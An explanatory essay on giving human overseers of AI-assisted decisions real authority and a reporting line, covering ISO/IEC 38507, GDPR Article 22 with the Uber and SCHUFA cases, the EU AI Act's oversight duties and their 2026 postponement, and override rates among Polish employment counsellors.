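# Giving human overseers of AI-assisted decisions the authority to decide and a known reporting line

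## What an overseer needs in order to change an outcome

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person, the overseer, watches the system's outputs and can step in when they are wrong. An overseer who checks cases one at a time is called a reviewer. Organisations depend on human oversight where software helps to decide about people, money or safety. For example, a bank may have a clerk check the loan applications its software has rejected, and a factory may post an operator beside a robot. Even a skilled and attentive overseer can make no difference, because noticing a wrong output does not change it. The overseer must either have the authority to decide that it should change or be able to reach someone with that authority in time.

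### England's exam grades in 2020

The British government cancelled the summer exams of 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, had schools submit the grade that teachers thought each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, along with a ranking of the pupils. A statistical model then predicted the spread of grades for each school in each subject from the school's past results, adjusted for the new year group's results in earlier exams. The ranking determined which pupil got which grade. Teachers' grades carried more weight only where a school had very few pupils in a subject.

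Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that the model put 39.1% of 718,276 A-level grades below what teachers had submitted, mostly by a single grade. A levels are the school-leaving exams that universities use for admission. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives the figure as about 40% of students. But Ofqual counted grades, so a pupil with three A levels appears three times, and the share of pupils who lost at least one grade was probably higher. Ofqual lowered the grades deliberately because using the teachers' grades would have raised the share of top A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, which it expected to undermine confidence in the results.

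People disagreed with that judgement, but according to EDPS, Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. Ofqual's *Minutes Emergency Board Meeting* (2020), from 13 May, show that the group had no vote but its chair did have access to the person who decided. The board delegated the final decisions on the model to one of Ofqual's executive directors, "in discussion with" the chair, who was also a member of the board.

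The Royal Statistical Society had less than that. Since April it had warned, among other things, that teachers' rankings of middling pupils are uncertain and that a school's past results may not be stable enough to rely on so heavily. It also thought the advisory group had too few independent members, and offered two of its own Fellows. The Royal Statistical Society (2020) told the Office for Statistics Regulation in a letter of 14 August that Ofqual had wanted a non-disclosure agreement, which the Society read as preventing the two from commenting on the final model for some years. The Society said it had objected and repeated its offer on other terms, but had never received an official response to its questions.

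Ofqual's board did hear the general complaint. Its minutes of 9 July (Ofqual, 2020) record that some stakeholders wanted more weight on teachers' grades, and that Ofqual held to its position. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that pupils eventually received the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher, which in effect abandoned the downgrades. EDPS uses the case as an example of oversight without authority, which seems fair for the advisory group. But rejecting an objection after hearing it is a different problem from not replying to it, and both happened in the summer of 2020.

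### The requirement in ISO/IEC 38507

The international standard ISO/IEC 38507, *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (2022), addresses this. Its guidance is voluntary, unlike the EU's AI Act, which requires organisations to assign overseers to high-risk systems. The standard is mainly for the governing body, meaning the board or equivalent that is accountable for the whole organisation.

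Clause 6.2, on oversight, includes the condition that a person either has decision-making authority or knows whom to ask for a decision, and also "knows to whom to report back". This condition appears in an extract in Unified Compliance's *Establish, implement, and maintain human oversight over artificial intelligence systems*, an entry in a catalogue of compliance controls. ISO sells the full text.

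Let A stand for authority to decide, that is, the recognised power to reject, change or stop an output without first getting permission. Let D stand for knowing the decider, the person to whom an overseer without that power takes a case. Let R stand for knowing whom to report back to. The condition is then

$$(A \lor D) \land R$$

or in words: A or D, and R in either case. The brackets matter. If the condition were A ∨ (D ∧ R), only people who have to ask for decisions would need to report, and a reviewer with full authority could put cases right all year without telling anyone. Under the wording of clause 6.2 that reviewer falls short.

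The condition most likely covers everyone who works with an AI system, whether or not their job title mentions oversight. The extract leaves out the line that introduces the condition, but lists it as a sub-point of the item directly after "adequate human oversight is in place while using AI". The law firm CMS, summarising the same guidance in *Governance of AI by organisations*, wrote that "any persons using AI" should have proper training and know how to raise concerns. That could be a lot of people, because ISO/IEC define the use of AI as developing or applying a system at any point in its life cycle. An engineer who maintains the model would count, as would a clerk who reads its output.

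Clause 6.3, in the extract from Unified Compliance, calls for the level of a decision to match the authority and responsibility of the person who takes it, so an organisation cannot leave a costly shutdown to someone it trusts only with small corrections. Under a nearby provision, the governing body stays accountable for everything the organisation does, including decisions made through AI, and cannot delegate that accountability to an overseer.

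The condition is weak because it only requires the overseer to know whom to contact, as the Royal Statistical Society did. A reviewer who can name the right manager satisfies D even if the manager is on holiday, and satisfies R even if nobody reads the reports. For the requirement to work, D must mean a decider who has the power to decide and answers before the output takes effect. R must mean a reporting line, which is a known route by which the overseer tells someone responsible what she found and did, and gets an answer.

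### What each part does

Suppose a lender's software counts refinanced loans twice and so refuses people who could afford to borrow. It handles 1,000 applications a week, and the fault affects 20 of them. A reviewer who checks one application in ten will see about two of the 20. What she can do about them depends on her position.

| What the reviewer has | The two cases she sees | The other 18, and next week's 20 |
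|---|---|---|
| Authority and a reporting line | She approves them | The lender can repair the software and reopen old refusals |
| A decider and a reporting line | The decider can approve them, if the answer comes in time | The lender can repair the software and reopen old refusals |
| Authority only | She approves them | They stay refused |
| A reporting line only | They stay refused | The lender can repair the software and reopen old refusals |
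| None of these | They stay refused | They stay refused |

Only the top two rows satisfy the ISO/IEC condition. When the reviewer approves a loan that the software refused, she overrides the software, meaning that she departs from its recommendation. When she passes the case to a decider, she escalates it. Escalation can get an applicant the same result as the reviewer's own authority would, but it takes longer, and the approval may come too late to be of much use if the seller has found another buyer.

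The row with authority only is the one an organisation is most likely to mistake for success. Every case the reviewer handles is decided correctly, but the fault goes on harming eighteen people a week whom she never sees. If managers look only at the files she handled, her corrections may hide the fault from them. In the row with a reporting line only, the lender learns of the fault and may fix it within a month, but the two people whose cases revealed it get nothing unless someone goes back to them.

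### Four conditions for effective oversight

Authority and a reporting line are not enough. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

One requirement is causal power, the ability to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and forward problems to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, which only seem to let a person intervene, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or acting in a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does. They still count options that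 are real but unattractive.

The overseer also needs epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she has to decide. She needs to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. Epistemic access includes knowing whom to ask and whom to tell, so two of the three terms in the ISO/IEC condition are, strictly speaking, conditions on knowledge.

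An overseer has self-control if she can choose any of the courses open to her and follow through. She loses it when she is exhausted or when the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The remaining condition is fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. An overseer of an admissions system who marks down applicants because of their race lacks fitting intentions, even if she has power, knowledge and self-control.

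All of this comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because a warehouse and a hospital need different amounts. They also point out that moral responsibility for something requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so an overseer who cannot affect an outcome is not morally responsible for it, even if the organisation has formally made them responsible. Organisations sometimes blame such overseers anyway. Madeleine Elish, whom EDPS cites, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator who absorbs the blame and so protects the machine's reputation.

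The conditions may also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants with one. This finding concerns participants' perceptions, not how many faults they would have caught, but it gives some reason to doubt that an organisation can make up for withholding authority from overseers by giving them better information.

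### What the design of the role can supply

Permission to act is the easiest of these things to provide, since the organisation only has to grant it, write it into a role description and then honour it. Sterz and colleagues leave it out of the sixteen factors that they think help or hinder oversight, although they say the list is incomplete and their own definition of oversight mentions authority. In their list, causal power comes from the technology (a way to intervene, a system that the overseer can adjust) and from the person's training and expertise, while time pressure reduces it. The ISO/IEC condition adds the missing permission, which matters because a working override button doesn't help a reviewer whose manager has told her not to press it.

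Role design can also supply much of the knowledge. Training people on real system errors helps them recognise such errors later, and a reviewer who forms her own view of a case before seeing the system's output is less likely to anchor on it. Self-control is harder to supply, because an employer can set reasonable hours and make the work varied enough to hold someone's interest, but staying attentive still depends on the reviewer.

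Of the things an overseer needs, good intentions are the hardest for an organisation to secure. It can at least avoid creating bad ones, for instance by not asking the same HR manager both to hire the strongest candidates and to check the hiring software for unfairness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions or conflicting interests from overseeing badly, and suggests only that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. The employer's priorities also seem to influence overseers strongly. EDPS describes experiments on hiring and lending decisions that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of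 fairness even when the company had only implied what those interests were.

The two parts of the ISO/IEC condition, authority and a reporting line, may also conflict. Having to explain a decision can make an overseer more careful, but Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that an overseer who must file a report each time she departs from the system, and doubts that she could justify doing so, may just go along with it. If so, a reporting line that requires reports only for overrides would weaken her authority to decide.

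### Automation bias and nominal oversight

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. It grows as the machine gets better, because it is rational to attend to something else when a system is nearly always right. Experts are prone to it too. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023 and cited by EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced and inexperienced readers.

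In nominal oversight, a person is formally in charge of checking but cannot in practice change the outcome. The overseer may see the error but be blocked by a rule, a missing control, or a decider who never replies. Fear can have much the same effect. EDPS notes that operators may hold back from overriding a system because of what could happen to them if it later turns out to have been right. It is hard to say whether such a person lacks power or only courage, and the answer probably depends on how real the threat is.

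The difference between automation bias and nominal oversight matters when an organisation interprets its override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that people depart from. Automation bias, nominal oversight or a system that is almost always right could each produce a rate close to zero. Training people to be more sceptical may help with automation bias, but it does nothing for a reviewer who already disagrees with the output and has no way to change it.

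## What European law requires of the person assigned, and how a court tested it

Two EU laws address oversight that exists only in name. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes about people on its own, and a reviewer who cannot change the outcome does not count as taking part. Courts have already ruled on this restriction, most usefully in a dispute between Uber and its drivers. The AI Act of 2024 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign overseers who have authority, but this duty will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

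### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as an automatic refusal of a mortgage would. Although the article is worded as a right, privacy regulators read it as a prohibition, so an organisation must comply whether or not anyone complains. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, report that most legal scholars and two Dutch district courts read it the same way.

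Despite the prohibition, an organisation may fully automate a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, present her side and contest the decision. As Lazcoz and de Hert note, the Italian regulator fined the food-delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because it had relied on its contracts with riders without providing these safeguards.

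An organisation can avoid all of this by having a person take part before the decision takes effect, because a decision that is not solely automated needs no exception. This makes a reviewer valuable to the organisation even if she does nothing. The Article 29 Working Party, which at the time brought together the EU's national privacy regulators, anticipated this problem in its guidelines of February 2018. The guidelines, quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by Spain's regulator, the AEPD, do not let an organisation escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision", and should consider all the relevant data.

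A decision is solely automated if no human being influences the result. Under the guidelines, this includes decisions where someone routinely applies the software's output without any actual influence on the result. A reviewer without authority has no such influence, because the output stands whatever she concludes. The decisions she reviews therefore count as solely automated, and the organisation is in breach unless one of the exceptions applies.

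The guidelines are stricter on one point than ISO/IEC 38507, which also accepts an overseer who knows whom to ask for a decision. Suppose a reviewer without authority reads 100 refusals and escalates five to a manager who can overturn them. The manager's involvement may well count for those five. Nobody with authority has looked at the other 95, so on a literal reading they are still solely automated. The reviewer arguably influenced them by choosing not to escalate, and the guidelines do not settle whether that is enough. An organisation that wants to be safe would give whoever reads each file the authority to overturn the refusal.

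AEPD has turned the test into criteria for assessing a reviewer. Confusingly, it uses "competence" to mean authority, in the legal sense of an assigned power. In its example, a judge receives a report that includes an algorithm's prediction of reoffending and decides on parole, and a prison officer must carry out the decision. The officer can't change the prediction or the decision, so the officer's part does not make the process human, though the judge's part might.

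AEPD also asks whether the reviewer has the training to dispute an output and whether anyone is pressing her not to. An employer that has paid for a system may discourage staff from questioning it, or limit how many decisions they can dispute, which leaves a reviewer without authority once she reaches the limit. Time also matters, because someone whom a system wrongly stops from boarding a flight gains little from a review after take-off. A reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute, which AEPD considers generally unfeasible. These criteria are recommendations, but they show how a regulator might find that a reviewer with full formal authority has no real influence.

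The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a wider revision of the GDPR. The campaign network EDRi objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states has since dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Commission's proposal is separate from the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, which is already law.

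### Uber's risk team in Krakow

Uber uses software to detect possible fraud by drivers. Four drivers sued the company in Amsterdam after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. They argued that the decisions were solely automated and asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that Article 15 of the GDPR grants in such cases.

Uber replied that people had made the decisions. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's summary, the company described a thorough investigation by a specialised team. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, an entry in a collection of labour rulings, adds that Uber's Operational Risk team deactivated a driver only if two employees agreed. If that was accurate, each of them had authority to decide, since either could keep the driver on the platform by disagreeing.

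The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account in March 2021 without examining how the team worked, because the drivers had not contested it. Dutch civil courts treat a party's uncontested statement as proven, as Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments*. The court concluded that the decisions were not solely automated and refused the drivers an explanation of the algorithm. Gellert and colleagues thought this part of the case clear-cut, because a whole team had taken the decisions.

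That month, the same court also ruled on Ola, a rival app whose software imposed a financial penalty on drivers when it classified a ride as invalid. The court treated this as a fully automated decision and ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and the role they played. Drivers for the first app, whose cases two people had supposedly reviewed, received no such explanation.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the Uber ruling on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, which summarises the appeal, reports Uber's claim that one or more people in its risk team in Krakow had investigated each case by hand after a fraud signal. The court held that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". (The summary ends by stating that human intervention was meaningful in all cases, but that contradicts its own account of the reasoning. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal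 rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), from the EU's agency for working conditions, confirms that the court rejected the "human in the loop" defence.)

The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers in this case or heard their side. The trade news site TaxiPoint reports that Uber had also failed to make the reviewers' qualifications clear. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes how Uber treated the deactivations as final, which left the drivers no second chance.

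The two courts seem to have differed over proof more than over law. Both asked whether people had intervened meaningfully, but in 2021 an uncontested description was enough, while in 2023 Uber had to support it. That burden fits the accountability principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR, which requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. In a separate case in February 2021, the District Court found that the dismissals of six other drivers were solely automated and ordered Uber to reinstate them, but it ruled by default because Uber had not appeared. Uber said it had only just learned of the case, according to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021). The appeal judgment is therefore the best test of the three, because it is the only one in which Uber had to support its account.

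In these accounts, the appeal court found that Uber had not proved that the staff in Krakow made a difference, not that they lacked authority. A rule that two people must agree is weak evidence that they make a difference, because both can agree with the software every time. Uber would have had a stronger case with records of the accounts that reviewers had kept open despite a fraud signal, including who decided and why. A reporting line routinely produces such records, so an organisation that gives reviewers authority but doesn't ask how they use it may later be unable to prove that they had it.

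In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal order to give drivers their information. By then the order concerned two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU, a further €4,000 was accruing for each day of delay. The foundation WIE International has since brought a collective claim that Uber's automatic setting of drivers' pay and its allocation of rides also breach Article 22.

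### The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores

Eight months after the Uber appeal, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a different arrangement, in which one company produces a score and another company's staff act on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and passes the result to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA said that the lenders made the decisions.

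The Court of Justice disagreed on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice also reasoned that counting only the lender's step as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the lender usually cannot explain the score and the agency would not be required to.

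The ruling limits the effect of a loan officer's formal authority. Gellert and colleagues had written in 2021 that Article 22 arguably does not apply where a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. After SCHUFA, that depends on how heavily the employee relies on the recommendation. If a bank's officers may ignore the score but do so only once in a thousand applications, the agency's score probably counts as the decision. This is so even if the officers have good reasons for following the score, such as its accuracy, because the test is how heavily the lender relies on it.

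The court's reasoning may not apply to a score that a bank calculates for its own staff to use, since the gap that worried the court comes from the agency and the lender being separate organisations. The ruling doesn't ban credit scoring. The exceptions in Article 22(2) remain, and the court left it to the German court to check whether national law validly authorised the practice.

### What provider and deployer owe under the AI Act

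Article 22 determines when a human's involvement in a decision counts. For high-risk systems, the AI Act goes further and requires organisations to use a capable person. These systems include those for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the provider implements oversight technically and the deployer assigns the people.

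The provider's part is in Article 14. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(4) it must supply the system in such a way that overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, can do the following:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
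- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Points (a) to (c) concern what the overseer knows, which Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and (d) and (e) concern what she can do, which they call causal power. But a provider can only make an override technically possible, so the deployer has to give her permission to use it. Point (b) is also modest, because an overseer can be aware of automation bias without resisting it. The Act doesn't specify how a provider should ensure that awareness.

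The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. The instructions for use must describe these measures, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the instructions. A provider could therefore write that the reviewer of a credit system must be able to reject any recommendation without a manager's approval. That would bind the deployer more tightly than the Act's general wording does.

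Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate. Separate checks matter because they reduce the chance of confirming a false match. If each person wrongly confirms a false match with probability $p$, and they judge independently, both will do so with probability $p^2$. With $p = 0.1$, the pair would pass one false match in 100 instead of one in ten. Any rule that two employees must agree loses this benefit if the second merely goes along with the first, in which case the rate stays at one in ten.

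Article 26(2) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The GDPR guidelines treat authority as a test of whether a human took part in the decision. Under Article 26(2), the organisation must give its overseers that authority even where a person plainly takes the final decision and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply.

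Article 26(5) sets out whom the deployer must inform when something goes wrong.

| What the deployer finds | Whom it must inform | What else it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information from ordinary monitoring | The provider | Keep monitoring according to the instructions for use |
| Reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if used as instructed | The provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay | Suspend use of the system |
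| A serious incident | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities, all immediately | If it can't reach the provider, follow the incident-reporting rules that normally bind the provider |

Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. Police forces do not have to pass on sensitive operational data.

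### What the Act leaves open

The Act does not define authority, which can range from rejecting one loan recommendation to switching off the whole lending system. Article 26(2) requires only the "necessary" authority and does not mention rank. Article 26(3) confirms that deployers are free to organise their own resources and activities when they implement the provider's measures. An employer could satisfy the Act by assigning a junior clerk who is really allowed to decide, but could fail to satisfy it by assigning a department head who has to ask permission.

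This vagueness causes trouble when a deployer has to suspend a system, because Article 26(5) assigns that duty to the organisation rather than to a particular person in it. A reviewer who may correct individual cases will rarely be allowed to shut down a system her whole department depends on. She needs to know who can make that decision, but the Act does not require her employer to tell her. Article 26 is more specific about police using biometric identification to search recorded footage for a particular suspect. They must request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, and must stop using the system at once if it is refused.

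The Act has almost no provisions on internal reporting by deployers. Every communication required by Article 26(5) goes from the deployer to someone outside the organisation. Yet a deployer has "reason to consider" that a system is dangerous only if what its reviewers notice reaches someone who will act on it, and the Act does not provide for that step. Article 17 requires providers to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff, but the Act imposes no general equivalent on deployers. The reporting condition in ISO/IEC 38507 fills part of the gap for organisations that follow the standard.

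The closest thing to an internal reporting line in EU law is whistleblower protection, which Article 87 of the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act. Employers with 50 or more workers must generally run a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. But this covers breaches of the law, and many faults are not breaches. A reviewer who notices that her lender's software counts refinanced loans twice needs to tell whoever maintains the software, the same day if possible, and a procedure for exposing wrongdoing is poorly suited to that.

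Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues more broadly that both laws neglect the quality of the human part of a decision and fail to fit overseers into an organisation's governance. She recommends that organisations write policies on reviewers' qualifications and performance, and assess the reviewers as well as the software. The Dutch privacy regulator's guide to designing the reviewer's role covers some of the same questions.

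### The 2026 amendment and the new dates

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postpones the duties in Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. The duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Until 2 December 2027, a deployer of a hiring or credit system has no duty under Article 26(2) to give its overseers authority, although Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply.

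Many systems may stay exempt for longer. The Act covers a high-risk system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's preamble, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. An employer could apparently start using a hiring tool in 2029 without having to assign an overseer, if the first copy was on the market by November 2027 and the design has not changed significantly since. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

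Factory robots are now largely outside the Act, because the amendment moved machinery into a group of products to which few of its articles apply directly. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028, and these must reflect the section of the Act that contains Article 14. Article 26 is not on the list of provisions to carry over. For an AI safety component in a machine, then, the EU has required that someone be able to intervene, but has not carried over the duty to appoint a person with authority to do so. (Employers still have duties under workplace safety law.)

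For other Annex I products, the Commission may limit Article 14 where existing product law gives equal or better protection, but it cannot limit Article 26 in this way. The amendment also softened the general duty to train staff in AI. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training, so the softer rule should not lower the standard for them. The Commission must now also cover Article 26 in its required guidelines on high-risk systems, which gives it an opportunity to explain what "authority" means.

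The delay came partly because technical standards were late. The European standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards body's listing, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives the draft's publication date as 7 August 2026 and the end of the public enquiry as 7 October 2026. The British listing, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 30 July. Even a finished version would have only indirect legal force. If the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. ISO and IEC have also been preparing guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which was still in development in early 2025. As an international standard, it would not create that presumption by itself.

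### Ben Green's objection

Some critics think laws of this kind do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. They defer to the software when it is wrong, or override it when it is right. Green argued that the policies make matters worse because an agency can point to its overseers to justify a system it should not be using. Officials and vendors then avoid responsibility for the system, and a front-line worker takes the blame.

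Green would therefore require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all for the decision in question and to produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan and reject it.

The GDPR offers some support for his objection, since adding a reviewer takes a decision out of Article 22 and so removes safeguards from the person it affects. This happened to the Uber drivers in 2021, when a description of a risk team was enough to deny them an explanation. They at least knew they had something to contest. Levitina points out that an organisation that claims human involvement may decide it need not tell people about the automation at all, and then nobody is likely to challenge it.

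Lazcoz and de Hert accept much of the criticism of human intervention, including that it is no panacea and that automation bias limits it, but they want to repair it rather than abandon it. They see its main purpose as keeping the organisation responsible for its decisions. They would use data protection impact assessments, the written risk assessments that the GDPR already requires for risky processing, to set up the reviewer's role and keep checking whether it has any effect. Levitina largely agrees and warns that oversight nobody assesses could leave people worse off.

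Green and these critics all want evidence that oversight works. They differ mainly over who should judge that evidence and when. An organisation writes its own impact assessment and generally doesn't have to publish it, so one content with nominal oversight can write a reassuring assessment of it. Green wants outsiders to see the evidence before the system is in use. The Uber case gives both sides a little support. The legal test exposed a review that Uber could not show to be meaningful, but only after an appeal, long after the drivers had lost their accounts.

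The criticism that oversight excuses a bad system applies less to the AI Act. Under Article 14(2), oversight is meant to deal with risks that may persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, and assigning an overseer doesn't release anyone from those requirements. This doesn't resolve Green's doubts about what overseers can do.

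## Polish employment offices: counsellors allowed to override and discouraged from doing so

The AI Act will require organisations to give overseers authority. Polish employment offices formally did so in 2014, when they began using software to sort unemployed people into groups with access to different kinds of help. The counsellors who interviewed people could change the software's result, but according to early figures they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases.

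### How the profiling worked

Poland has local employment offices in almost 350 towns and cities. They register unemployed people, pay benefits and offer training, subsidies and other help, though there isn't enough for everyone who needs it. Before 2014, access to this help depended on belonging to one of several broad groups named in the law, such as the long-term unemployed. Policy-makers criticised that system for letting staff make arbitrary choices and presented profiling as an objective replacement.

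*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) describes a 24-question questionnaire. The software filled in eight answers from the office's records, including age, sex, education, disability, length of unemployment, and any refused jobs or missed appointments. A counsellor asked the remaining questions in an interview and chose each answer from a fixed list. The ministry of labour advised counsellors to hide the lists from the people they interviewed, because it expected them to give false answers to get more help.

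Each answer carried a score. The software combined the scores into two totals, called "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness", and used them to assign one of three profiles. It followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. The ministry had tuned the formula to divide people among the profiles in proportions it chose in advance, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work.

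| Profile | "Employment potential" | Share of people | Help they could apply for |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | 2% | A limited range, including a subsidy to start a business, and more if the office thought they needed it |
| II | Average | 65% | The widest range |
| III | Lowest | 33% | None of the regular programmes, only two special programmes or outsourced services, which offices seldom ran |

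The shares come from *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. A wrong profile mattered most at the boundary between Profiles II and III, because most people in Profile III were in practice offered nothing.

People had no procedure for appealing against their profile and didn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked. One man told the researchers that he did not know which profile he had or what the profiles were. This left the counsellor as the main safeguard. On paper she had authority to decide, because she could accept or change the profile the software produced, though she had to type a justification for any change.

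### How often counsellors used the override

Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights foundation, studied the scheme early on, in an October 2015 report summarised in Panoptykon (2016). The foundation gathered statistics from 100 employment offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. The report was mainly about secrecy and discrimination and recommended a right of appeal. The ministry had refused to publish the scoring rules, saying they were not public information, until a court ruled against it in 2016.

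In a later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why counsellors who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to override it. Interviews are a good way to discover such reasons, but they can't establish how much each one contributed to the low override rate.

The most precise figure for the override rate, 0.58% of all profilings, comes from a 2015 ministry document that the two researchers cite in their 2018 article, so it describes the scheme's early period. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* (2019), by Jędrzej Niklas, who co-wrote the Panoptykon report, gives a similar rate of just under one in 100, based on early statistics. Later figures were higher but stayed below 4%.

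The 2018 article also reports that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. If each counsellor had profiled about that many, a rate of 0.58% would mean 1.4 overrides per counsellor. Spread at random, those overrides would have left about three-quarters of counsellors with at least one. The real share was under half, which suggests that some counsellors or offices overrode much more readily than others. (Differences in how many interviews each counsellor did could also explain part of the gap.)

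So the override worked, and about half of the counsellors had used it. Sterz and colleagues would count it as a real option, although many counsellors found it unattractive.

### What stood between the power and its use

Counsellors had very little time. The reform gave them new duties without adding staff, and at the start they had to profile everyone already registered as well as newcomers. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes at most. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors did not ask some of the questions at all. A counsellor working at that speed may never learn enough about a person to see that the profile is wrong. If she does see it, typing a justification takes time away from the next interview.

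The justification also exposed the counsellor to scrutiny, because the software recorded every change and the ministry could inspect the record. She saw a message, highlighted in green, saying that she "should remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". Accepting a profile required no explanation, so a counsellor who was unsure could avoid attention by leaving it unchanged. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. This fits what Sterz and colleagues hypothesize about requiring reports only for overrides.

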